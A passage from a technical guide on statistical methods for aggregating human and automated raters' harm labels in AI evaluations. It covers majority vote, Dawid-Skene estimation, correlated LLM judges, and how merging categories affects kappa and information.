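| Severity-adjusted score | Each rater's severity is constant, and the average rater sets the right standard | Strictness or leniency that was justified | Different raters grade different items, with enough overlap |
| Discussion | Raters can find the answer by comparing reasons | Their independent opinions, unless someone records them first | Oversights and unclear rubrics |
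| Expert adjudication | The expert is right, and so are the labels nobody disputed | The original ratings of disputed items | Questions that expertise can settle |
| One serious flag | False alarms are rare | Every "harmless" rating of a flagged item | Grave harms; screening before a second check |
| Probabilistic model | Usually one true label and independent errors | Sincere disagreement, which it counts as error | A right answer exists and each rater has graded many items |
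| Soft label | The spread of ratings is meaningful | Who gave each rating | Matters of opinion; users who want to set their own cut-off |

The severity adjustment subtracts each rater's effect, as estimated by the additive model, from their ratings. The effects are −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C. On response 2, A's rating rises from 2 to 3 and C's falls from 5 to 4, so the median becomes 3. The means don't change when everyone grades every response, because the three adjustments cancel. The adjustment matters more when some ratings are missing. If C alone had graded response 1, the raw label would be 3 (harmful) and the adjusted label would be 2 (harmless). The adjustment can also remove the effect of a considered standard, such as the third psychiatrist's standard for disclosing the AI's limits.

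### When majority vote helps and when it fails

Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such raters, the majority is right on 94.2%. Taking the majority lowers accuracy if raters are usually wrong. If three raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

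Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, and each rater catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each rater is then right on 94% of responses, but the majority vote still misses half of the harmful ones. The next table shows the expected results for 1,000 responses.

| Raters who flag the response | Harmful responses | Harmless responses | Chance that the response is harmful |
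|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 873.3 | 1.4% |
| One | 37.5 | 26.5 | 59% |
| Two | 37.5 | 0.3 | 99% |
| Three | 12.5 | 0.0 | Over 99.9% |

Majority vote counts only the last two rows as harmful, so it gives a harm rate of 5% instead of 10%. It labels the 64 responses with a single flag as harmless, although 59% of them are harmful. More raters wouldn't help, because a majority of nine would also miss half of the harmful responses. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) points out that a majority recovers the true label only if raters are right more often than not on both kinds of item.

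An evaluator who needs only the harm rate can correct it without labelling any response. A single rater flags 5.9% of responses, and

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.059 - 0.01}{0.50 - 0.01} = 0.10$$

The correction depends on knowing the error rates accurately. If the evaluator believed that the false-alarm rate was 2%, the answer would be 8%.

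### Letting one serious flag decide

If one flag is enough to label a response harmful, the three raters catch 87.5 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flag 27 harmless ones, which gives a harm rate of 11.4%. This is much closer to the true rate than the majority's 5%, but the advantage depends on how common harm is. If only 1% of responses were harmful, a response flagged by only one of the three raters would have an 11% chance of being harmful, and the rule would give a harm rate of 3.8%, nearly four times too high.

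Under this rule, the measured rate also rises with the number of raters, from 11.4% with three to 17.8% with nine, because there are more chances for a false alarm. Two models' harm rates are therefore comparable only if each response had the same number of raters. One remedy is to count only ratings in the top category, as in the "any rater gives a 5" row. Another is to give flagged responses a second check before assigning a final label.

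A softer version weights high ratings more heavily without letting one of them settle the matter. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use a risk-averse average of satisfaction scores to choose between possible AI responses, so that a response some people strongly dislike loses to one that most people find acceptable. The equivalent for harm ratings is

$$H_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta x_j}\right)$$

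where the $x_j$ are the K ratings of one item. With β near zero this is almost the mean, and with a large β it is almost the highest rating. Responses 2 and 4 both have a mean of 3, but with β = 1 response 2 scores 4.0 and response 4 scores 3.3. The formula can't tell whether C's 5 is a valid warning or a slip, so β has to reflect how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm.

### Adjudication

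Evaluators often settle disagreements by discussion or by asking another person to decide. Kraus and Kroll argue that whether to do this depends on the task. Some tasks have an answer that can be read directly from the text, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement on these is a mistake to fix. Others have a workable definition that leaves some cases ambiguous. A third kind, such as identifying sexist language, requires people to draw on their own beliefs, and here Kraus and Kroll recommend keeping the disagreement. A single harm rubric can contain questions of all three kinds.

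An adjudicator can strongly influence the final labels. The published rates in *DisaBench* imply that the fifth rater, who settled disagreements, judged 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful. Those 57 make up nearly half of the 124 harmful labels in the final dataset. If the fifth rater had been unusually strict or lenient, no other rating would have corrected the labels for the disputed responses.

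When an adjudicator reviews only disputed items, mistakes that the raters share go uncorrected. If two raters each miss half of the harmful responses independently, a quarter of those responses get past both raters and never reach the adjudicator. With a true harm rate of 10%, the final labels would show a rate of 7.5% even if the adjudicator made no errors. Having the adjudicator also rate a random sample of undisputed items, without seeing the earlier ratings, would reveal these shared mistakes.

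### The Dawid-Skene model

Calculating the 59% in the flagging example required knowing the raters' error rates, which are usually unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them for medical records, where observers record facts about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

The model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true category. For the raters in the flagging example it is:

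| True category | Rated harmful | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 50% |
| Harmless | 1% | 99% |

The evaluator knows neither the true labels nor these tables, so the method starts with a guess at the labels and alternates between two calculations. It fills in the tables by counting, using the current estimate of the labels, and then uses the tables and Bayes' rule to update the probability that each item is harmful.

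Let $\gamma_{ic}$ be the probability that item *i* belongs to category *c*, $\mu_c$ the share of items in that category, and $\pi_r[c,o]$ the probability that rater *r* gives label *o* to an item whose true category is *c*. The M-step updates the shares and confusion matrices from the current probabilities:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ic} \qquad \pi_r[c,o] = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ir}=o}\gamma_{ic}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ic}}$$

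Here $y_{ir}$ is the label that rater *r* gave item *i*, and the sums for a rater cover only the items that rater graded. The E-step then updates the probabilities:

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c\prod_r \pi_r[c,y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'}\mu_{c'}\prod_r \pi_r[c',y_{ir}]}$$

The steps repeat until the fit stops improving. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if each rater behaves the same way throughout and the raters' errors are independent given the true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states both assumptions.

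We can work through one round with the small table, counting a rating of 3 or more as a flag. A flags only response 3, B flags 3 and 4, and C flags all four. A first guess at the probability that each response is harmful is the share of raters who flagged it, which gives 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 0.67. These add up to 2.33 harmful responses and 1.67 harmless ones, so the estimated harm rate is 58%.

A flagged only response 3, which counts as fully harmful, so the M-step estimates A's catch rate as 1/2.33 = 0.43 and A's false-alarm rate as 0. B flagged 1.67 of the 2.33 harmful responses and 0.33 of the 1.67 harmless ones, so B's catch rate is 0.71 and B's false-alarm rate is 0.20. C's rates are both 1.

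In the E-step, response 4 has a flag from B and C but not from A. The two products are

$$\text{harmful: } 0.58 \times 0.57 \times 0.71 \times 1 = 0.238 \qquad \text{harmless: } 0.42 \times 1 \times 0.20 \times 1 = 0.083$$

and the new probability of harm is 0.238/(0.238 + 0.083) = 0.74.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 58% |
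| After one round | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 55% |

C would have flagged every response whether or not it was harmful, so C's flags no longer affect the result, whereas a majority vote would still count them.

After many more rounds, the estimates for responses 1 and 2 approach 0 and the estimate for response 4 settles at about 0.84. These figures deserve little trust. With suitable error rates for A and B, any value from 0 to 1 for response 4 fits the twelve ratings equally well, so the 0.84 comes from the starting guess. A's false-alarm rate of 0 is also doubtful because it is based on fewer than two harmless responses, yet it implies that any flag from A proves harm. Adding prior distributions to the model prevents estimates of exactly 0 or 1, but it can't make up for the lack of evidence.

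### Where the model fails

**Shared errors.** If two raters miss the same harmful responses, their agreement makes both look accurate, and the Dawid-Skene model gives less weight to a third rater who correctly flagged those responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, on three collections with 100 human labels per item, and treated the majority human label as correct. On one collection, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of items and a plain majority vote of the language models on 72.0%. On another, Dawid-Skene did slightly better, 89.5% to 88.7%, so shared errors don't always make it less accurate than voting.

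Zhang and Martinez found a more consistent failure when they asked the same language model for ten ratings of each item. They fitted a statistical model closely related to Dawid-Skene, which treats the ten ratings as independent. The statistical model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. When they added a parameter for the correlation between ratings, the intervals contained that value 90% of the time on the balanced half of their benchmark. This version generally needs at least five ratings per item, because with four, two different sets of error rates can sometimes fit the data equally well.

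Estimating a confusion matrix for each rater can take more ratings than each rater gives. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that a confusion matrix for *K* categories has *K*(*K* − 1) free values. On a five-point harm scale, that is 20 per rater. If 100 crowd workers grade 20 responses each, the model has to estimate 2,000 error rates from 2,000 ratings. The model also ignores the order of the scale, so it treats mistaking a 5 for a 4 as no closer to correct than mistaking it for a 1. The calculation may also stop at a solution that isn't the best, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) warns that the quality of the result is hard to characterise in general.

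Suppose raters sincerely disagree about mild insults, with 70 of 100 always considering them harmless and 30 always considering them harmful. The model would typically estimate that the 30 have a high false-positive rate, and label the insults harmless with near certainty. Collecting more ratings would strengthen that result, because the model assumes a single true label and can only account for a consistent minority as rater error.

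Two later models change some of these assumptions. GLAD, from 2009, gives each item a difficulty and each rater an ability, so a mistake on a hard item counts less against the rater. MACE, from 2013, assumes that each rating is either the true label or a careless answer that follows the rater's own habits, which suits crowdsourcing platforms where some people click at random. Both models still assume one true label per item and independent raters.

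### Soft labels and expected credit

A soft label keeps the distribution of possible labels instead of a single winner, but the same number can mean two things. In DICES-350, 59% of the raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, which describes how opinion was divided. In the flagging example, a response with one flag had a 59% chance of being harmful, which describes the evaluator's uncertainty about a fact. Adding raters would make the first figure more precise but would move the second towards 0% or 100%.

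In the flagging example, averaging the share of raters who flag each response gives a harm rate of 5.9%, which is too low because every harm a rater misses lowers the average. Each response's probability of being harmful is 1.4%, 59%, 99% or nearly 100%, and averaging these probabilities across all responses gives the correct rate, 10%. Turning them into yes-or-no labels with a cut-off at 50% gives 11.4%. An evaluator with a good model of the raters' errors therefore has a reason to use the unrounded probabilities.

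Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, apply this idea to ranking AI systems. Their method estimates confusion matrices as Dawid and Skene did, with priors to keep the estimates away from 0 and 1, and gives each response an expected credit:

$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\,v(c)$$

where *v*(*c*) is the value of each quality level, for example 0, 0.5 and 1. A response with a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct gets 0.85. A system's score is its average credit, with error bars from resampling the responses.

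The researchers care most about whether a ranking stays the same when some raters drop out. A majority decided by one vote can flip if one person leaves, while expected credit usually changes only a little. Using 65 people's judgements of six language models on MT-Bench, they removed raters at random and measured how much each model's rank varied. The standard deviation averaged 0.26 places for majority vote, 0.22 for Dawid-Skene with hard labels and 0.20 for expected credit. These differences are small, and with all the raters included, the three methods put the models in the same order. The choice of method affected scores more than ranks. One model scored 0.48 by majority vote and 0.62 by expected credit.

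The other real datasets give little support. Two of them, on abusive conversations and factual accuracy, compared only two systems each, and every method gave perfectly stable rankings. On the fourth, which had 39 medical summaries and two raters, expected credit gave less stable rankings than majority vote (0.59 against 0.50).

In simulations with known answers, Dawid-Skene with hard labels always had the smallest error in the systems' scores. Bonagiri and colleagues report that expected credit consistently beat majority vote, but in their own results expected credit had the larger error in six of the 24 settings, including the one with only three ratings per response. Its advantage over majority vote was clearest when 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, where its mean squared error was a third lower. When the simulations varied the number of ratings per response, expected credit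 and Dawid-Skene were equally stable, so most of the benefit seems to come from modelling the raters rather than from keeping the probabilities.

The method also inherits the assumption of independent errors, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

Several of these rules depend on independence, so it helps to measure how far a panel falls short of it. If K raters' errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

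$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1 + (K-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent raters would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The limit is 1/ρ, however many raters the evaluator adds. This limit applies to human raters too, since they can share errors. The formula describes how precise an average is but doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. An evaluator also can't use it to detect a bias that affects every rater on every item.

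### Adding automated graders

Language models are cheap graders, so an evaluator may want to add several to a human panel. But measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that even a large group of models is equivalent to only a few independent graders.

| Study | Automated graders | Task | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | One model, ten ratings per item (seven models tested) | Does an answer match the reference? | 1.1 to 1.8 |
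| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, two prompts each | Which response is better? | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models from different companies | Which response is better? | 1.4 |

Asking one model repeatedly is least useful because the randomness in its answers is small compared with the errors it repeats. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different families. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items in one collection and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Simulated panels of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, but the simulation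 drew each label from the pool of all human answers, so it didn't account for individual people's habits.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports results on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. The most accurate majority vote on these pairs, at 71.3%, combined six leading models with five small ones that were less accurate but made different mistakes.

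Treating every vote as independent evidence can also change an evaluation's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether ten graders preferred the reference response. In up to 28% of the sets, the result was significant when they counted 1,000 separate votes but not when they counted 100 pairs. They also found that majority decisions can get worse even as average correlation falls, if the errors become concentrated in a subgroup of graders. Correlated errors don't always require a more complex voting rule, however. When they used 100 trusted labels to pick the best rule, the result was plain majority on all eight factuality datasets they tried.

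The effective number is different if the goal is to estimate how people's opinions divide. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 models with the spread of human labels on each item. On three language tasks, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A different panel of 32 models, which rated 1,000 online comments for toxicity, was as accurate as 1.5 people. They project that unlimited similar models would raise the figures for the language tasks only to between 2.4 and 4.0. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones improved both accuracy and diversity. They chose and tested those panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

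When correlations differ between pairs of graders in a mixed panel, the effective number of graders is $K^2/\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}$, where the sum includes each grader's correlation of 1 with itself. For example, three people's errors might have a correlation of 0.1 with one another and with those of any automated grader, while the automated graders' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another.

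| Panel | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Three people | 2.5 |
| Three people and one automated grader | 3.1 |
| Three people and three automated graders | 3.0 |
| Three people and the average of three automated graders, as one vote | 3.2 |

When every grader has an equal vote, adding the second and third automated graders makes the panel slightly worse, because the errors all three share count three times. In a majority vote, the three can also outvote people who agree with one another for good reasons. Giving the automated graders one shared vote avoids both problems.

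### Validating an automated grader against human labels

Evaluators usually check an automated grader against human labels before relying on it. This check treats the human labels as correct, but Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, warn that treating one observer as error-free biases the estimated error rates of the others.

Suppose the human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with them on 90% of items and appear to be wrong on the rest. A grader that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the humans' errors, would agree with them on 86%. A grader that is right 90% of the time, but makes half of its mistakes on items the humans also got wrong, would agree with them on 90%. An evaluator who chose between the last two graders by their agreement with the human labels would pick the less accurate one.

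The distortion can be severe when people miss many harms. In the flagging example, the majority vote marks half of the harmful responses as harmless. A perfect automated grader would flag twice as many responses as the majority vote does, and half of its correct flags would look like false alarms. If the developer then adjusted the grader to match the human labels, the grader would learn to miss the same harms.

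Errors in the reference labels also make automated graders look more alike than they are. When a label is wrong, every grader that judged the item correctly is counted as mistaken. If three graders are each independently wrong on 5% of items, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong, the measured correlation between the graders' errors is 0.45. Hossain and colleagues tested for this effect by flipping up to 10% of the reference labels at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that test used the small models, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few extra errors made little difference. The three leading models disagreed with only about 8% of the labels in the main benchmark, so wrong labels could account for a good part of their apparent similarity there.

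Li and colleagues found a similar effect with small human samples. When they used five human labels per item as the reference instead of 100, one of their measures of the panel's effective size fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on one task and from 6.5 to 4.3 on another. The models' answers hadn't changed, but chance variation in the five labels had shifted every model's error in the same direction.

A validation study can reduce these problems by having careful reviewers judge a random sample of items without seeing the grader's labels or the human ones. The sample should include items where the two agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would correct some of the humans' mistakes but miss those the grader shares. The study should also report how often a single human rater agrees with the reviewers. A grader that agrees with the reviewers on 85% of items may be a good substitute for raters who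 agree with them on 80%, but a poor one for raters who agree on 95%.

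## What merging categories does to agreement and to information

Merging categories means treating two or more labels as one, which removes any disagreements between those labels. For example, if raters keep confusing refusals with safe partial answers, an evaluator can count both as "not harmful". Agreement usually improves, but the merged label may hide a difference that the evaluation is meant to detect.

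### When a merger raises kappa

In 1986, H. J. A. Schouten worked out exactly when merging two categories raises Cohen's kappa, and used the result to find categories that raters have trouble telling apart. His condition is the starting point for Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*. Let $d_{ij}$ be the share of items that one rater puts in category *i* and the other in category *j*, and let $c_{ij}$ be the share expected by chance. Merging *i* and *j* raises kappa if and only if

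$$\frac{d_{ij}}{c_{ij}} > \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e} = 1-\kappa$$

The left side compares the number of disagreements between these two categories with the number expected by chance, and the right side does the same for all disagreements. Merging them therefore raises kappa if raters confuse these two categories more, relative to chance, than they confuse categories in general.

Suppose two raters sort 100 responses into three categories.

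| First rater | Second rater: refusal | Second rater: safe partial answer | Second rater: harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 30 |

All 30 disagreements are between refusals and safe partial answers. Chance alone would produce 24.5, so the ratio of observed to expected disagreements for this pair is 1.22, above the threshold of 0.45. The ratio for the other two pairs is zero.

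| Merger | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.335 | 0.55 |
| Refusal and safe partial answer | 1.00 | 0.580 | 1.00 |
| Safe partial answer and harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Refusal and harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.545 | 0.34 |

Merging safe partial answers with harmful ones creates no new disagreements, so kappa falls only because chance agreement rises. Merging refusals with harmful answers would make no sense, but it gives the same kappa because the formula doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

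Merging the two categories that raters confuse most often can lower kappa. Warrens uses data in which the mother and father in 200 families each chose one of three personality types to describe their oldest child, with a kappa of 0.492. The parents split between types 1 and 2 in 12% of families, more than between any other two types. Merging these types lowers kappa to 0.308, because both are so common that chance would produce such a split in 33% of families. Parents split between types 2 and 3 in 8% of families, close to the 9% expected by chance, and merging these two types raises kappa to 0.560.

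### Why some merger almost always raises kappa

Warrens's main result is that with three or more categories, merging at least one pair raises kappa and merging at least one other pair lowers it. This is because the original kappa is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by merging each pair in turn. The average holds because each disagreement involves one pair of categories and disappears only when that pair is merged. Across all the single-pair mergers, every disagreement therefore disappears once, and so does every disagreement expected by chance.

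Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, proves this for every type of merger. The weight of each merged table is one minus its chance agreement. For the 100 responses, that gives

$$\frac{0.42 \times 1.00 + 0.455 \times 0.341 + 0.455 \times 0.341}{0.42 + 0.455 + 0.455} = \frac{0.73}{1.33} = 0.55$$

An average lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so unless every merger gives the same kappa, at least one raises kappa and at least one lowers it. The 2010 proof applies this reasoning to the ratios in Schouten's condition, whose weighted average is 1 − κ.

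The exceptions are tables in which every pair of categories has the same ratio. If the raters agree perfectly, every ratio is zero and kappa stays at 1. *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* (Warrens, 2014) gives a less obvious example, in which two observers sort 50 items into three categories. The rows of their table are 22, 2, 0; 4, 10, 0; and 4, 2, 6. Kappa is 0.60 whichever two categories are merged.

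This example also shows a mistake in the 2010 theorem, which requires only that the table contain two different nonzero numbers off the diagonal. The correct condition is that the ratios are not all equal. The 50-item table has both 2s and 4s off the diagonal, so it meets the theorem's condition, but merging categories never changes its kappa. Merging does change kappa in the table of refusals and partial answers, even though its only nonzero numbers off the diagonal are two 15s.

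An evaluator can keep merging categories until only two are left. Warrens shows this with a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons. Successive mergers raise kappa from 0.18 to 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41, while a different sequence lowers it to −0.28. With five unordered categories, there are 50 ways to merge some of them without merging them all, so someone who tries every way and reports the highest kappa will usually show a large improvement.

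Merging categories can also raise other measures of agreement. Percent agreement can never fall, because a merger can remove disagreements but can't create them. The coefficient S sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, proves that at least one merger will raise S unless agreement is already perfect.

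With three or more raters, whether merging categories raises or lowers kappa can depend on how agreement is defined. Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, gives an example in which three pathologists classified 118 slides. After the two mildest categories were merged, merging the next mildest into them lowered the kappa based on pairs of raters from 0.468 to 0.440. The same step raised the kappa that requires all three raters to agree from 0.432 to 0.441.

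Some merger would raise kappa in almost any table, so a rise in kappa is not evidence that a merger is right. But a large rise from merging a particular pair suggests that raters confuse those two categories. The cause might be that the labels mean the same thing, or that the rubric explains an important distinction badly, and kappa can't show which. Warrens warns that a merged scale may be more reliable but no longer make sense as a measure.

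The kappa of 1.00 is still useful because it shows that the two raters agree completely about which responses are harmful. An evaluator can report it alongside the 0.55 without discarding any labels. Warrens recommends reporting the overall kappa together with a separate kappa for each category against all the others.

### When a merger loses information

How much information a merger loses depends on the target, which is whatever the evaluator wants the labels to detect or predict. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model will give harmful details if the user asks again. The evaluator repeats the request behind each of the 70 responses that neither rater called harmful, and the model gives harmful details in 28 cases.

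| Labels from the two raters | Responses | Model gives way | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "refusal" | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| One of each | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Both "safe partial answer" | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| After merging: "not harmful" | 70 | 28 | 40% |

The raters agree on these two labels only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 within the 70 responses. Even so, the labels separate responses with a 5% risk from those with a 75% risk. Merging the labels raises the overall kappa from 0.55 to 1.00 but makes it impossible to tell the two groups apart.

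Information theory provides a way to measure the loss. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no target with probability *p* is its entropy,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The information in a set of labels is the uncertainty without them minus the average uncertainty with them:

$$I = h(\bar{p}) - \sum_k s_k\,h(p_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of responses with label *k*, $p_k$ is the probability of the target given that label, and $\bar{p}$ is the overall probability. If the 30 split cases divide evenly, one rater's refusals have a 20% chance of giving way and the same rater's safe partial answers have a 60% chance. That rater's labels carry 0.971 − 0.846 = 0.125 bits of information per response. Both raters' labels together carry 0.24 bits, and the merged label carries none.

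Merging can never add information about a target, because anyone who has the original labels can work out the merged ones. It loses none only if both labels imply the same probability of the target. This is because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so the uncertainty at the average of two different probabilities is always greater than the average of their uncertainties. If refusals and safe partial answers both gave way 40% of the time, for example, merging them would lose no information about the target.

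The loss can hide a difference between models. Suppose two models each give 30 harmful answers in 100, and the rates of 20% for refusals and 60% for safe partial answers apply to both. The first model also gives 60 refusals and 10 safe partial answers, and the second gives 10 refusals and 60 safe partial answers. The models look identical under the merged labels, but an evaluator with the original labels would expect the first to give way on 18 of its 70 refusals and safe partial answers, and the second on 38.

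Merging two categories may lose information about one target but not about another. If the evaluator only wants to know whether a response is harmful as it stands, and refusals and safe partial answers never are, then both labels imply a zero probability of harm, and merging them loses no information about it.

The two probabilities must also match within any groups that the analysis distinguishes. Suppose refusals and safe partial answers both give way 20% of the time overall. On medical prompts, refusals give way 10% of the time and safe partial answers 30%, while on weapons prompts, which are equally common, the rates are reversed. Merging the two labels then loses information if the analysis takes topic into account, but not otherwise.

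The rule that merging never adds information applies to labels that raters have already given. Offering raters fewer categories from the start could make the task easier and the labels more accurate, but it could also change how they use the remaining categories. Wright and Linacre (1992), in *Combining and Splitting Categories*, report that David Andrich, a specialist in Rasch models, argues that ordered categories partly define one another. Raters who see only "harmless" and "harmful" may therefore draw the line in a different place from raters who also have a category in between.

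### Cutting an ordered scale

Turning a five-point harm scale into "harmful" and "harmless" also merges categories. A cut at 3 merges 1 and 2 into "harmless" and 3, 4 and 5 into "harmful". Majority vote over the twelve ratings from A, B and C labels 100% of the responses harmful with a cut at 2, 50% at 3, 25% at 4 and none at 5.

A cut at 3 loses no information only if ratings of 3, 4 and 5 all imply the same probability of the target. That is unlikely on a scale designed to distinguish mild harm from extreme harm.

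Raters may also agree well at one cut and badly at another. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) gives the results for two of the pathologists, who classified the slides on a five-point scale from negative to invasive carcinoma.

| Slides counted as positive | First pathologist | Second pathologist | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories 2 to 5 | 78% | 77% | 0.78 |
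| Categories 3 to 5 | 56% | 67% | 0.66 |
| Categories 4 and 5 | 24% | 8% | 0.46 |
| Category 5 | 5% | 3% | 0.66 |

Linearly weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the number of steps between the ratings, is 0.65 for the whole scale. It is always a weighted average of the kappas at the separate cuts, so it can be high even when the kappa at one cut is low. At the cut between 3 and 4, the first pathologist counted nearly three times as many slides as the second, including every slide that the second counted. An evaluator who published a rate based on that cut but reported only the whole-scale kappa of 0.65 would make the rate look more reliable than it is.

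Merging adjacent categories can also raise or lower weighted kappa when more than two categories remain. Warrens (2015), in *Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories*, proves this for linear weights and for a more general version that lets the researcher set the distances between categories. As with unweighted kappa, at least one possible merger will generally raise weighted kappa.

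Quadratic weights penalise each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) shows that quadratically weighted kappa tends to increase with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, while linearly weighted kappa seems less sensitive to that number. A study with a five-point scale may therefore report a higher quadratic kappa than one with a three-point scale, even if its raters are no better.

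Merging also affects the statistical models used to adjust for raters. In a cumulative-link model, joining two neighbouring categories only removes the threshold between them, and the item and rater effects keep their meaning. However, Wright and Linacre cite work showing that data that fit a Rasch model with one set of categories will generally not fit it after neighbouring categories are joined. They still support merging when it improves the measurement and the evaluator can explain why the joined categories represent the same level of what is being measured.

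### What a cut costs in statistical power

Cutting a scale usually makes a difference between two models harder to detect. Suppose raters' impressions of harm follow a normal distribution, and one model's responses are all slightly more harmful than the other's. If a share *p* of the responses falls above the cut, at the point *z* on the normal curve, then the yes-or-no labels keep this fraction of the statistical information about the difference:

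$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at the cut.

| Share of responses above the cut | Information kept | Responses needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times as many |
| 2% | 12% | 8.4 times as many |

Merging loses the most information when few responses are above the cut, as in most evaluations of well-behaved models. This loss is relative to a continuous scale. Merging the categories of a five-point scale loses less, especially if raters give nearly every response a 1.

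The practical evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often reduce an ordered scale of recovery to "good" or "poor". The protocol for *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (2023) cites a finding by Armstrong and Sloan that this increases the variance of the estimated odds ratio by 25% to 50%. An evaluator would need about 25% to 50% more responses to make up for the lost precision.

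The loss of information can be larger. *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials* (2011) reanalysed the CRASH trial in traumatic brain injury. The treatment effect was not significant with two outcome categories but was highly significant with the full scale, which yielded 2 to 2.5 times as much information from the same patients.

*Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* (2021) is a closer parallel to comparing AI models. In its simulations, based on stroke and brain-injury patients, keeping the full scale substantially reduced the number of patients needed to detect differences between hospitals, without producing more false positives. The reduction may be smaller when human raters grade AI responses, because adding responses doesn't reduce the error from differences among raters.

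A cut is reasonable when the decision depends on one threshold, such as whether a response provides usable instructions for a weapon. An analysis of the full scale can also mislead. Many such analyses assume proportional odds, meaning that the odds ratio between two groups is the same at every cut. If a treatment helps at some cuts and harms at others, the effects can cancel out, according to the completed review of ordinal outcomes in trials (2024). *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) describes a stroke trial in which patients given the drug alteplase had both more good outcomes and more poor ones than the control group.

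A new version of an AI model could produce the same pattern. In this hypothetical example, each version gives 100 responses.

| | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Mean | Harm rate, cut at 3 | Harm rate, cut at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 38 | 2 | 1.84 | 40% | 2% |
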